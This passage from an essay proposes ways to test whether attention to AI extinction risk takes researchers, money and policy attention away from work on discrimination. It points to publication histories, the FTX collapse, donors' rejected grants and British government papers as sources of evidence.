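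For research, someone could trace the earlier work of the people who wrote the 1,282 safety papers of 2025. If many had been studying discrimination, safety drew them away from it, which it didn't do if most came from general machine learning. The collapse of the FTX fund in November 2022 is hard to use as a test because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and interest in both safety and ethics grew. Otherwise, if the two fields compete for researchers, ethics should have gained some when safety lost a large source of money.

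Donors' records of the grants they considered and rejected would show what their spending on AI safety replaced. If a foundation cut its support for work on discrimination when it began paying for AI safety, that would be clear evidence for the critics' claim that attention to extinction takes money from present victims.

In law, drafts, amendments and ministers' correspondence can help show whether attention to extinction took anything from present victims. The British government's papers from early 2025 may explain why officials removed bias from the institute's remit. If they did so to free staff for research on losing control of AI, the critics are right about Britain. If they wanted to please Washington or avoid arguments about free speech, fear of extinction played little part in the decision.
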